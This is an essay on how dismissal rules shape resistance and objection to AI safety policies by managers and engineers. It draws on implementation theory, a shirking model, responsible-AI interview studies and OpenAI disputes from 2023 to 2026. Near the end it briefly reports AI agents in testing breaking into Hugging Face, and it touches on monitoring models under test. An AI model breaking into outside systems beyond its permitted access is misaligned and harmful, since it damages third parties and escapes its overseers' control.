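# How job protection affects resistance to AI safety policies by middle managers and engineers

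## Who carries out a safety policy, and what dismissal rules change

An AI safety policy is a rule that an organisation's leadership or a government sets to limit harm from AI systems. It may require tests before a company releases a model, security measures against theft, or monitoring of how people use a product. Executives and officials adopt these policies, but the people who carry them out are mostly mid-level staff, such as research leads, product managers and engineers, who had little part in writing them. There is often an implementation gap, which is a difference between what a policy requires and what these staff do.

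Job protection is any rule that requires an employer to have a valid reason or follow a set procedure before dismissing someone. Civil-service rules, academic tenure, union contracts and unfair-dismissal law all provide some protection. The opposite of job protection is at-will employment, the default in the United States, under which an employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid.

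Staff who are hard to dismiss may stall safety policies more than staff whom an employer can dismiss at will, but job protection also helps staff who object when a policy is about to be broken. A manager who dislikes a testing rule has less to fear from ignoring it if he knows that removing him would take a year of hearings. The same protection helps an engineer who tells her director that the company is about to break its own rule. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress the engineer's side in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters. They conclude that a critic without independence, influence or protection from retaliation (punishment for reporting or objecting to a breach) may add only the appearance of scrutiny. They base this on past accidents and did not measure anything inside AI companies.

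No well-documented case has surfaced of staff with job protection stalling a safety policy at an AI company, so any answer has to draw on theory and on other kinds of work. It also has to be careful about what would count as stalling.

### From the signature to the test run

The larger AI companies publish their safety policies, which include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these policies often, and the details differ, but the policies cover much the same topics. They list dangerous abilities that a model might have, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and commit the company to testing for them. They require stronger safeguards when the tests give certain results. They also cover who decides on a release and how the company secures the model's weights (the numbers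 that training produces, and the main thing a thief would want).

A safety policy might require the company to test every new model before release to see whether it will help with cyberattacks. The chain that follows is invented but ordinary.

The chief executive approves the sentence, which leaves open what counts as "new" and what counts as a test. A research lead picks the tasks and decides what score would be worrying. She also decides how hard the testers should try, which matters a lot because a model that fails a task after one bare instruction may succeed with software tools and twenty attempts. A product manager schedules five working days for the test between the end of training and the launch. He also decides whether next month's update is a new model or a new version of the old one.

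The job now goes to an engineer, who books the processors, connects the model to the test software and starts the runs. Some runs crash, and with two days left she has to choose between repeating them and counting them as tasks the model could not do. She sends up a page of notes on her results, which managers shorten to a paragraph and then to one line in the release memo that the chief executive signs.

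Everyone in this chain used discretion to decide how, or whether, the rule applied to the case before them, and no one openly broke it. Even so, a weak test can look exactly like a strong one to the people at the top. According to Kroll and colleagues, the pressures on staff in AI organisations mostly favour speed, where targets reward releases and growth and safety reviewers have no veto.

### What resistance looks like

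Resistance means knowingly refusing, delaying, diluting or working around a policy. Slippage is an unintentional failure to carry out a policy, caused by error, overload or unclear wording. The two can be very hard to tell apart from the outside, and some forms of resistance are much harder to spot than others.

Open objection is the easiest form of resistance to recognize, because nobody mistakes it for an accident. The research lead tells the executive that the cyberattack test is worthless or costs too much, and perhaps refuses to run it. Open objection also does the least hidden damage, since the leadership knows about the problem and can respond.

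Delay is harder to identify as resistance. The product manager lets the safety test slip past the launch date, or the engineer puts it behind her other work, but an overloaded engineer with no objection to the test would do the same. Any visible difference would be in the rest of the work, which an overloaded person also delivers late but someone resisting one rule tends to deliver on time.

Minimal compliance means running the test with the fewest tasks and the least effort that could still count as a test. Someone who misread the instructions could produce the same thin result, but she would presumably fix it once a colleague pointed out the mistake. What happens after the correction therefore helps distinguish minimal compliance from misunderstanding.

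A product manager can avoid a safety policy by reclassifying a model so that the policy doesn't cover it. If the policy covers "new models", the manager calls this one an update. Vague wording also leads honest people to choose that label, and there may be no right answer. It is fairer to suspect the manager when the label changed once the deadline was near, or when the marketing department is describing the "update" as a breakthrough.

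Someone who requests an exemption accepts that the rule applies and asks to skip it once. The request leaves a written record, unlike slippage, where nobody asks. One exemption may be sensible, but twenty can make the rule meaningless even if every decision follows the procedure.

Employees can also work around the rule, for instance by giving customers an untested model as a "research preview", a category the release policy does not mention. This usually takes some planning, so it is less likely to be innocent, although a new employee who copies a colleague's shortcut may not know that it bypasses the rule.

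Middle managers admit to this sort of behaviour. In *Intended or unintended strategy*, Christie and Tippmann (2023) interviewed 40 of them, mostly in large finance, oil, retail and technology companies, about 122 strategies that their superiors had handed down. One manager, describing a strategy he had little enthusiasm for, spoke of ticking boxes and said "this would be just for show". Another reported pausing and delaying things but never stopping a proposal outright. The researchers coded 92 of the 122 strategies (75%) as implemented very late, with substantial changes or not at all.

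The contrast between the two groups of strategies is more informative than that headline figure. In the strategies that went astray, managers reported relying on their own judgement 92% of the time, against 7% in those that went to plan. They reported working with their superiors in 27% of the strategies that went astray and 87% of the others. These figures rest on the managers' own recollections, and most of the managers came from the first author's professional network. Christie and Tippmann did not try to judge whether the deviations did harm, and some may have been improvements. They did notice that managers in heavily regulated financial firms had less scope to deviate, so a 75% failure rate for ordinary business plans is a poor guide to what happens when a regulator backs a safety rule.

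The classic explanation for why managers resist a policy is self-interest. *Strategy implementation versus middle management self‐interest* (Guth and Macmillan, 1986) starts from expectancy theory, in which people put in effort when they expect it to succeed and to bring them something they value. Guth and Macmillan added the idea of "counter effort", in which the same reasoning leads managers to work against a strategy they expect to hurt them. They found what they described as "strong, if indirect" evidence that such managers redirect a strategy, delay it, lower the quality of the work or sabotage it completely.

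Self-interest can also give staff at an AI company reasons to resist a safety policy. The product manager's bonus may depend on the launch date, and the research lead may lose computing time to tests that advance nobody's research. But self-interest doesn't explain all resistance. One manager interviewed by Christie and Tippmann said he disagreed with about 10% of a strategy because some parts did not seem feasible. Similarly, a research lead who thinks a safety test measures nothing useful may weaken it without feeling guilty.

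### Gaps without a saboteur

A policy can also fail when everybody is in favour of it. *Implementation*, a 1973 book by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, describes a surprising example, which *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) retells. In that account, a US agency, the Economic Development Administration, set out to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. It would fund a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire. The money was available, local people seemed to support the plan and there was little open conflict, but several years later almost nothing had happened.

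Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the number of agreements that the project needed from different people. Contemporary Thinkers' page on *Implementation* summarises the statistical argument that, even in near-ideal conditions, the probability of success falls sharply as the number of required clearances grows. If a policy needs n independent approvals, each with probability s, the probability of getting them all is sⁿ. With 70 approvals, that is about 49% if each has a 99% chance, and about 3% if each has a 95% chance.

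Suppose an engineer at an AI company needs eight approvals to run a test, for processors, data, staff time, access to the model and so on. If each has a 95% chance of being granted, independently of the others, she would get all eight about 66% of the time. Roughly one test in three would lack at least one approval, even if nobody opposed the testing.

Criticisms of this model undermine its estimate of the effect's size, but not the effect's direction. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found that the model's "proof" depends on its assumptions, that its probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of how policies get carried out. If each of the 70 approvers had a second, independent chance to agree after a refusal, a 95% chance of approval would become 99.75%, and the whole chain would succeed about 84% of the time instead of 3%. Independence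 is also doubtful, since a single message from the chief executive could change all the answers at once. O'Toole also complains that the theory was fitted to a gripping story afterwards.

The effect of a missing approval also depends on what it holds up. If the engineer needs permission before she can test, each missing approval weakens the safety policy, but if the product manager needs her approval before he can launch, a missing approval delays the product and leaves the safety policy intact.

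Michael Lipsky, another political scientist, traced the gap between policy and practice to the working conditions of "street-level bureaucrats", such as teachers, police officers and social workers. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of his book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, they have to interpret policy case by case, with huge caseloads, ambiguous goals and too few resources. They cope by using routines and shortcuts, and on Lipsky's account those routines become, in effect, the policy that the public receives.

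The analogy with Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats is loose, because an engineer running safety tests has no queue of citizens at her desk. But she does have more tests than time, a vaguely worded threshold, and many small decisions that nobody above her will review. Her rule for crashed runs is in practice part of the company's safety policy. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* criticizes Lipsky for paying too little attention to managers, who have considerable discretion of their own and shape what the staff below them can do. That criticism applies with some force here, since the product manager who allowed five days for the test had already determined much of what the engineer could find.

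One explanation for resistance to a safety policy is that it starts with senior management. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them, and that doing so brings legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival. When these structures suit the work badly, organisations loosen internal coordination and control, and daily work departs from the formal rules, which is called decoupling. An AI company that decoupled its safety policy would publish a testing rule, reassure its customers and regulators, and go on releasing models as before. Meyer and Rowan's theory does not show that any AI company does this, but it means that an engineer who skips a test may be doing what her superiors want, or at least something they would rather not hear about.

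The threat of dismissal affects some of these causes much more than others. It can persuade a product manager who is protecting his bonus to change his mind. An engineer who is short of time will have no more hours in her week, though the threat may affect which duties she neglects. It also does little about the need for approval from eight well-meaning departments. Where leaders have decoupled the policy from practice, nobody wants to dismiss the person who ignores it. Comparing only the number of missed tests in protected and unprotected workplaces would therefore mix causes that job protection affects with causes that it barely affects.

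### Who must prove what

Employees can be "hard to dismiss" under several quite different legal arrangements. The table compares these by who has to prove what, and to whom. It shows only the usual pattern, because contracts and statutes vary.

| Arrangement | Who must prove what | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| At-will employment | The employer need not prove a good reason. An employee who claims that the real reason was illegal has to prove it. | A court or government agency, after the dismissal |
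| Union contract | The employer must prove "just cause", such as misconduct or persistently poor work. | An outside arbitrator, if the union pursues the case |
| US civil-service rules | The agency must give notice and reasons, hear the employee's reply and, on appeal, back its charges with evidence. | Agency officials first, then an appeals board |
| Academic tenure | The university must prove adequate cause, such as serious misconduct or incompetence. | Usually a panel of faculty, with the governing board deciding last |
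| Unfair-dismissal law (British version) | The employer must show a reason of a kind that the law accepts. Most employees need a minimum period of service before they can claim. | A tribunal, after the dismissal, which also decides whether the employer acted reasonably |

Most engineers at US AI companies have no union contract and work at will. A British engineer has more protection, but her employer can still dismiss her first and defend the decision later. If she challenges the dismissal and wins, the usual remedy is money rather than her job back. A tenured professor has the most protection of the three, because the university has to make its case before dismissing him.

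The burden of proof protects some forms of resistance more than others. An employer can probably prove that a manager refused a direct instruction to run a test, but it will be much harder to prove that he called a model an "update" in bad faith or that a test was deliberately thin. If job protection does shelter obstruction, it probably shelters these quiet forms most, which also look the most like slippage.

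Laws against retaliation protect at-will employees who object only if they make certain kinds of complaint, often about illegal conduct. Breaking a company's own safety policy is not always illegal, so an engineer who reports that her employer has broken a voluntary promise may have no statutory protection.

### The price of a breach and the price of an objection

All these arrangements change the odds that breaking the rules ends in dismissal. A model from labour economics helps show how much that matters. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) developed it in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* to explain why unemployment persists, not to study safety rules. In their model, employers cannot watch everyone all the time, so workers who dislike effort will shirk unless they have something to lose.

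In their model a worker who makes an effort bears a cost e per unit of time, and a worker who shirks saves it. Let p be the chance per unit of time that the employer catches a shirker. (Shapiro and Stiglitz use the letter q for this, but q is needed for something else below.) Anyone whom the firm catches loses the job. Write V for the value of having the job and U for the value of being unemployed, both counted over the worker's whole future. Shirking saves e and risks an expected loss of p × (V − U), so the worker makes the effort only if

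p × (V − U) ≥ e.

Detection always leads to dismissal in this setup, and that is exactly the assumption that job protection breaks. So let q be the chance of dismissal once the employer has detected the breach. The chance of losing the job through shirking falls from p to p × q, and the rest of the algebra goes through unchanged. An engineer who loses her job is also more likely to join another company than to stay unemployed, so replace U with her outside option, the value of the best job available to her elsewhere. Call the difference L. The expected cost of a breach is then

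p × q × L.

Someone who cares about nothing else will break the rule whenever the gain is larger than this.

In a hypothetical case, a product manager is tempted to skip a test, and there is a 20% chance that anyone finds out (p = 0.2). His job is worth $200,000 more to him than the next best one, perhaps because he would forfeit company shares by leaving. If detection leads to dismissal half the time (q = 0.5), the expected cost of skipping the test is $20,000. Under strong job protection, with q = 0.05, it is $2,000. If launching on time earns him a $5,000 bonus, the threat of dismissal deters him in the first case but not the second.

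If a rival company would hire him next week at nearly the same pay, L is only $10,000. Protection still cuts the expected cost from $1,000 to $100, but it no longer changes what he does, because he takes the bonus either way. Shapiro and Stiglitz derive the extreme case, in which workers could immediately get an equivalent job after a dismissal and no threat of dismissal would stop them from shirking. For AI staff with several job offers, the state of the job market may matter more than the employment contract.

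An employer who cannot easily dismiss people has other options, and the model gives a sense of their limits. It could watch more closely. But with q at 0.05 and L at $200,000, even certain detection (p = 1) only brings the expected cost to $10,000, half of what it was without protection. It could also pay more, so that the job is worth keeping. With q included, the lowest wage that prevents shirking becomes

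r × U + e + (r + b) × e / (p × q),

where r is the rate at which workers discount the future and b is the rate at which they leave for unrelated reasons. Cutting q to a tenth makes the last term ten times larger. The same term grows with b, since people who expect to leave soon anyway have less reason to behave. That could be a real problem in an industry where staff move often between companies.

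Dismissal is the only punishment in the model, because Shapiro and Stiglitz reason that a worker whose wage was cut would simply shirk again. Actual companies can also withhold a bonus or promotion, or take away a project, even when a manager is protected from dismissal. Shapiro and Stiglitz also assume that dismissal carries no stigma. If other companies avoid people who lost a job for breaking safety rules, L is larger than the difference in pay. Finally, many engineers run tests properly because they think the tests matter, and the formula does not include that motive.

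The same expression gives the expected loss from objecting. Suppose the engineer learns that the product manager plans to skip the test, and that her director approves. If she objects to the director's face, he is certain to notice, so p = 1. Let q now be the chance that he responds by dismissing her. With L again at $200,000, her expected loss is $100,000 if q is 0.5 and $10,000 if q is 0.05. Easier dismissal therefore deters the engineer as well as the product manager. In this example it deters her more, because her objection is much more visible than the product manager's breach. She also gets no bonus if she turns out to be right.

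Stronger protection from dismissal makes it safer to speak up, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will listen. Kroll and colleagues recount that before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster of 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly about launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch.

The manager and the engineer need not have the same q, which is probably the most important thing the simple example leaves out. Each one's q depends on what their superiors want. A director who cares about the test will use an at-will contract to dismiss the manager who skipped it, and will have no reason to dismiss the engineer. A director who cares about the launch date will keep the manager under any employment law in the table, and may dismiss the engineer if the law lets him. Legislators can try to separate the two cases by banning retaliation,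 which lowers the risk for objectors without protecting people who skip tests. But the engineer then has to prove why she lost her job, and an at-will employer can usually give some other reason, since it doesn't need a good one.

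## Responsible-AI teams and product managers in technology companies

Technology companies gave their product teams AI policies for several years before publishing the safety policies described above. The earlier policies, called "responsible AI" or "AI ethics", dealt mostly with fairness between groups of users, privacy and transparency. Researchers have interviewed many of the people involved, mainly in the United States, where dismissal is easy. These interviews are the closest thing to direct evidence on how mid-level staff treat an AI policy set by their superiors, although a biased advertising system is a different problem from a model that helps with cyberattacks.

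*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies published before September 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States. The review concludes that awareness has grown and the work has become more routine, but that training and support from employers are still uneven. Four interview studies are detailed enough to show where a policy stalls.

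### Ethics staff without authority

The earliest of the four studies, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), describes companies that had barely begun responsible-AI work. It draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and eleven worked on them as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble getting credit for the work in their performance reviews. One interviewee described the usual response to a new concern as "Whose job is this?"

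Most interviewees said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Some used the fear of bad press by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out. But a manager who ignored a volunteer's worries about bias was often not resisting a policy, because no policy required him to act.

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups discussed how to fix an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted many people, from board members to individual employees with whistleblower protection, to be able to veto an AI system. The participants were self-selected enthusiasts, so their answers are evidence of what people in the field wanted but don't show whether such vetoes work.

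A few years later, large companies had hired staff to work on AI ethics, who spent much of their time persuading product teams one at a time. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, of whom 21 worked mainly on ethics and four on machine learning more generally. Many others declined, often because of non-disclosure agreements. One interviewee, called Dave in the paper, would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person was there when he presented his results. Another, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product.

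Product teams were mostly friendly, but some got defensive, and others acknowledged a criticism and said they would not act on it. Ethics staff tended to focus on the teams that cared and sometimes gave up on the rest, so the teams that most needed checking may have got the least.

When a review threatened to delay a launch, the product usually launched on schedule anyway. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, recalled pressure to meet leadership's deadline for releasing the product, but no hostility from product teams. The companies judged teams on numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics staff had to argue in those terms. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that slowing the product down would cost less money than leaving it alone. He never saw evidence that concrete. He also had three bosses in three months,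 because the company kept reorganising.

Several interviewees felt that pressing the point put their jobs or careers at risk. Sam said it was risky to call loudly for more brakes. Dave left one company because he expected to spot a problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle, and he realised there were "really no protections in place for me". His story supports the idea that easy dismissal deters objectors, although it is one man's account of a risk he foresaw rather than a punishment he received.

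Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether their companies had a responsible-AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. The sample is too small to prove much, but managers who don't know that a responsible-AI team exists cannot be deliberately defying it.

By 2023 some companies required an ethics review before release. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 professionals at eight companies in the United States, held between February and July 2023. It found that ethics staff had far more say over measuring a problem than over fixing it. One applied scientist joined the work on a major product three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had clear ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

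Some of what these interviewees described looks like obstruction. One said that product teams had not given ethics staff access to the customer version of a product, so the staff had to write their own scripts to collect data from it. Another said that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Ethics staff also complained of quick patches, such as a company-wide list of blocked terms that was added before some public demonstrations and broke other systems. In one dispute over a generative AI product, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it accepted more cautious settings elsewhere.

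The law changed product teams' behaviour more reliably than anything else. One participant said that if a single lawyer told a team that regulation required something, this would override any amount of disagreement from executives. A public scandal also gave ethics staff more power for a while. Where there was no legal risk and fairness would clearly hurt the product, another participant saw "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". The study's title refers to the narrow kind of ethics that remains, which goes ahead when it also counts as legal compliance, product quality or crisis management.

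Some of the ethics staff did not want more power. Several saw their role as providing information, and one who was frustrated by the compromises still thought product managers should make the final decision.

### What product managers say they do

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, 80% of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in several countries through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Engineers and ethics staff tend to see product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a risky product goes ahead. The managers did not feel especially powerful and saw themselves more as guardrails, upholding standards that their superiors had set.

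The sample calls for caution because Google funded the study and an unnamed large technology company in California circulated the call for interviewees. Only 49% of the survey respondents gave "product manager" as their role, and most of the others worked in product marketing, design or engineering. Respondents qualified by using generative AI at work, so some may never have put it into a product.

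When nobody had made responsible AI part of their job, some managers assumed that it was somebody else's. Peter (another pseudonym) said that a product had to go through so many teams and so much bureaucracy before reaching the market that he trusted his colleagues to have approved it already. This assumption was most common in large companies with specialised teams. If engineers leave the decision to product managers, and product managers leave it to senior managers who never hear about the problem, a company can skip a check without anyone deciding to.

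The survey suggests that uncertainty about what "responsibility" meant was a bigger problem than confusion over whose job it was. About 77% of respondents said it was unclear what "responsibility" looked like, while only 17% were unclear about what was expected of them or how the subject related to their role. In addition, 46% lacked resources or tools, and 37% cited a lack of incentives.

Most respondents had taken some action, but usually an easy one. About 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, 43% had taken training, 30% had tested for bias, and 25% had audited their AI tools. Only 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Of the actions listed, this is the closest to the tests for dangerous abilities in a frontier company's safety policy. About 20% had done nothing. In the interviews, managers talked about checking whether a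 model's answers made sense and keeping private data out of other companies' models, which rarely delays a product or needs a superior's approval.

Delaying a product could hurt a manager's career. Jae, one of the interviewees, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff" and warned of disaster if a company blocked launches without telling people how to move forward. Protection from dismissal would not help much, because a manager with a secure job can still miss a promotion.

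To find out which conditions went with which practices, Smith and colleagues ran a logistic regression for each of eight practices. It related whether respondents had adopted the practice to whether they reported leadership commitment, principles, a policy on generative AI, or clear incentives at work, with controls for company size and industry. The results are odds ratios. If a share p₀ of people adopt a practice without some condition and a share p₁ adopt it with that condition, the odds ratio is

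[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

The largest odds ratio, 14.44, is between having a company policy and doing adversarial testing. The researchers say a policy makes the testing fourteen times more likely, which overstates the association because odds are not probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that about 43% of people with a policy did, a little under nine times as many. The difference between odds and probabilities matters more for common practices. The odds ratio between having principles and protecting data privacy was 1.83, which would correspond to an increase from, say, 40% to 55%.

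Even a ninefold difference is enormous, and the policy may not explain all of it. As the researchers suggest, a company that takes the subject seriously may well write a policy and set up a testing team in the same year. Someone who does adversarial testing is also more likely to know that the policy exists.

In the survey, principles were associated with all eight practices, as were leadership commitment and formal policies. The regressions treat principles and leadership commitment as separate conditions, so they do not test whether one works only alongside the other. The evidence that principles need backing comes from the interviews. Jill described a void between what companies write in their mission statements and what they do. Jack said managers had to tell employees how the company would measure them on responsibility, because otherwise everyone would look at their growth and speed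 targets. A principle such as fairness doesn't specify which test a product manager should run, who will pay for it or how many days the launch can slip.

Clear incentives were significantly linked to six of the eight practices. The exceptions were protecting privacy and building in transparency, which both take fairly few resources. This fits the idea that managers can do small things on their own but need support from their superiors for things that take more resources. The fit is imperfect, because asking about a model's data and limitations also takes few resources, yet it was linked to incentives.

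### Rules that make work for other teams

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, imagined ten employees who worry about catastrophic risk at an AI company that mostly does not. They have little computing power and less political influence. He argued that their safety measures must require almost nothing from anyone else, because the company will roll back any measure that makes another team's work harder. He therefore favoured techniques that complicate only the safety team's own work.

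A commenter with experience at Google replied that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without affecting other people's work, because even finding out how a system works means bothering busy people for information. The commenter allowed one likely exception, monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact, though even that would make a little work for others. Another commenter agreed, saying that production systems often barely work and any change might break them. The reply in the thread was that Google's systems are more complicated than most, and that the proposal was mainly about AI that companies use internally. Neither side offered data.

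The interviews with ethics staff support part of each position. Some teams built fairness measures into the software their companies used to compare versions of a product, so engineers saw the results without extra work. This was easy to accept, but one of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed pointed out that getting a measure included is different from getting people to act on it. The measures may have stayed in the software partly because engineers could ignore them.

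Compulsory release reviews are a counterexample to Shlegeris's claim if it is meant to apply to all companies, because they lasted even though they made work for product teams. At some companies the reviews were optional at first, and ethics staff chased teams to take part. They became compulsory once leaders backed them. Shlegeris was describing a company whose leaders would not give that backing, and his prediction is more plausible there.

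Teams can accept a task because the law requires it without seeing much value in it. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), researchers held a workshop with developers to work through the requirements of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The developers rated the benefit of one documentation requirement, beyond compliance itself, as "negligible", and worried about keeping the documents up to date. They already had their own ways of managing risk and thought the law's formal process would help auditors more than it helped them. The researchers warned that such compliance could become symbolic. Minimal compliance might begin this way among developers who have no objection to safety, and employers would find it very hard to punish because the paperwork would be in order.

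Shlegeris also said that all his ten employees can do is make it easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them. Job protection would make them harder to fire, so they could annoy more people without losing their jobs. But it would not stop the company from removing the safety measure.

### Resistance, incentives or a choice by executives

Some product teams in these studies clearly rejected advice from ethics staff. Where the ethics team could only recommend, product managers had the authority to refuse, so refusing was not resistance to a policy. Hiding a release date from a team that was supposed to review the product would be a better example of resistance, if the manager did it to avoid the review. The interviews don't establish that motive, and companies also keep release dates secret for commercial reasons.

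Incentives explain more of the evidence than hostility to ethics does. Managers did what took little effort, put off what would delay a launch, and changed course when a lawyer or a scandal changed the consequences. If they had simply been hostile, they would probably have fought the lawyers too. Sam's recollection that teams were friendly but had no time also fits this explanation.

But executives set most of those incentives. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if that meant getting in the way of a launch. Both Ali and colleagues and Ahlawat and colleagues interpret their results as decoupling, which fairly describes the gap between published principles and products but leaves open whether executives wanted the gap or just never funded the work to close it. A director called Siva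 told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team, because his company already reviewed its launches and a small team could not audit everything. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva might have believed what he said or been protecting his launches.

Product managers were most likely responding mainly to incentives that their superiors had set or tolerated. If so, making the managers easier to dismiss would change little, because their superiors did not want to dismiss them for launching on time. Ethics staff were in a weaker position. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the interview and some after. Job protection might not have helped them much, because even strict dismissal rules usually let employers cut posts for economic reasons.

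These studies could easily have missed deliberate resistance. Only four of the 77 interviews in the three studies of ethics staff were with people outside the field, so their accounts of product managers come mostly from the managers' critics. Smith and colleagues did interview product managers, but nobody observed them at work, and those who took part may have been unusually interested in responsible AI. A manager who had quietly weakened a test would have had little reason to volunteer.

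None of the four studies compares employees under different dismissal rules. The closest evidence is a 2022 study by Sloane and Zakrzewski, which Smith and colleagues cite. It found that German start-ups successfully implemented ethical practices when they treated them as a shared responsibility and drew on established habits of group decision-making. That finding does not address how hard it was to dismiss employees.

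The survey by Smith and colleagues included people under different employment laws, with about 160 respondents (53%) in the United States and 80 (26%) in the United Kingdom. In the whole sample, 14% had done adversarial testing. A comparison of that rate between the two countries would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so it could reveal a large difference but not a modest one. Even a large difference might come from regulation or the kinds of company that respondents worked for, rather than job protection.

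## OpenAI: safety staff, executives and release deadlines, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's safety staff and executives have had a long series of public disputes, and in most of them the staff wanted more caution than the executives did. Like most US employers, OpenAI can generally dismiss people at will. The disputes therefore give some idea of what staff without job protection dare to say and what they lose their jobs for, but they can't show how engineers with protection would behave.

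### Secrets and shares, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 OpenAI had a "superalignment" team to keep its research from accidentally producing a superintelligent AI that nobody could control. In April 2024 the company fired a researcher from that team and a colleague who had also spent time on it. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, they were fired for allegedly leaking information, but it was unclear what information.

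The leadership had set the confidentiality rule that staff allegedly broke. The researcher from the superalignment team denied breaking it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three researchers outside the company. He also said that he had taken security concerns to the board and that the leak was a pretext for firing him. The blogger thezvi finds this credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If so, he was objecting to weak security, and his superiors used a secrecy rule to get rid of him.

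Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, left that year and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article in favour of a federal law. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

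Kokotajlo's case doesn't neatly fit the p × q × L model, which multiplies the chances of detection and dismissal by the loss from dismissal. He had already resigned, but the company could still make it expensive for him to criticize it, so no rule about dismissal would have helped him.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

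### Warnings about testing

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell which account is right, and a colleague deciding whether to object to the next launch probably couldn't either.

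The clearest evidence of a conflict between safety and a release date comes from a New York Times report that DT Next reprinted. Some months before July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI then took no extra security measures. Employees had also asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and they said executives dismissed the questions or acted too slowly.

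The Times saw the emails, so this evidence is better than the recollections in most of the interview studies. But the employees are anonymous, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, which does not contradict the employees' account of the emails.

It is less clear that the executives broke a rule. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president and its chief information security officer made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. If the president and the security officer turned down the request, they had the authority to do so. The Times report does not identify a written policy that required more monitoring. If there was none, the executives chose to keep a policy weak, which is different from resisting it.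 If OpenAI's published safety policy did promise the monitoring, their refusal would be a good example of decoupling.

The two employees apparently kept their jobs. They objected in writing without any special protection, and they failed because the people they wrote to rejected their objections. Stronger job protection might have let them object more often or more forcefully, but it would not have given them a veto.

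Outside researchers, whom OpenAI could not fire, also failed to get a quick hearing. In July researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems, and the chief information security officer called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another group reported a serious flaw through the official programme, but the report stalled until one of them contacted friends at the company.

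### New rules after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Over the next few months, OpenAI's leadership adopted much stricter policies, including the closer monitoring that the two employees had wanted. The company introduced a new monitoring system, made engineers use tougher safeguards when testing, and began to share more about cases of models behaving badly, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

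OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, worked in OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators more access, after Anthropic made a similar promise.

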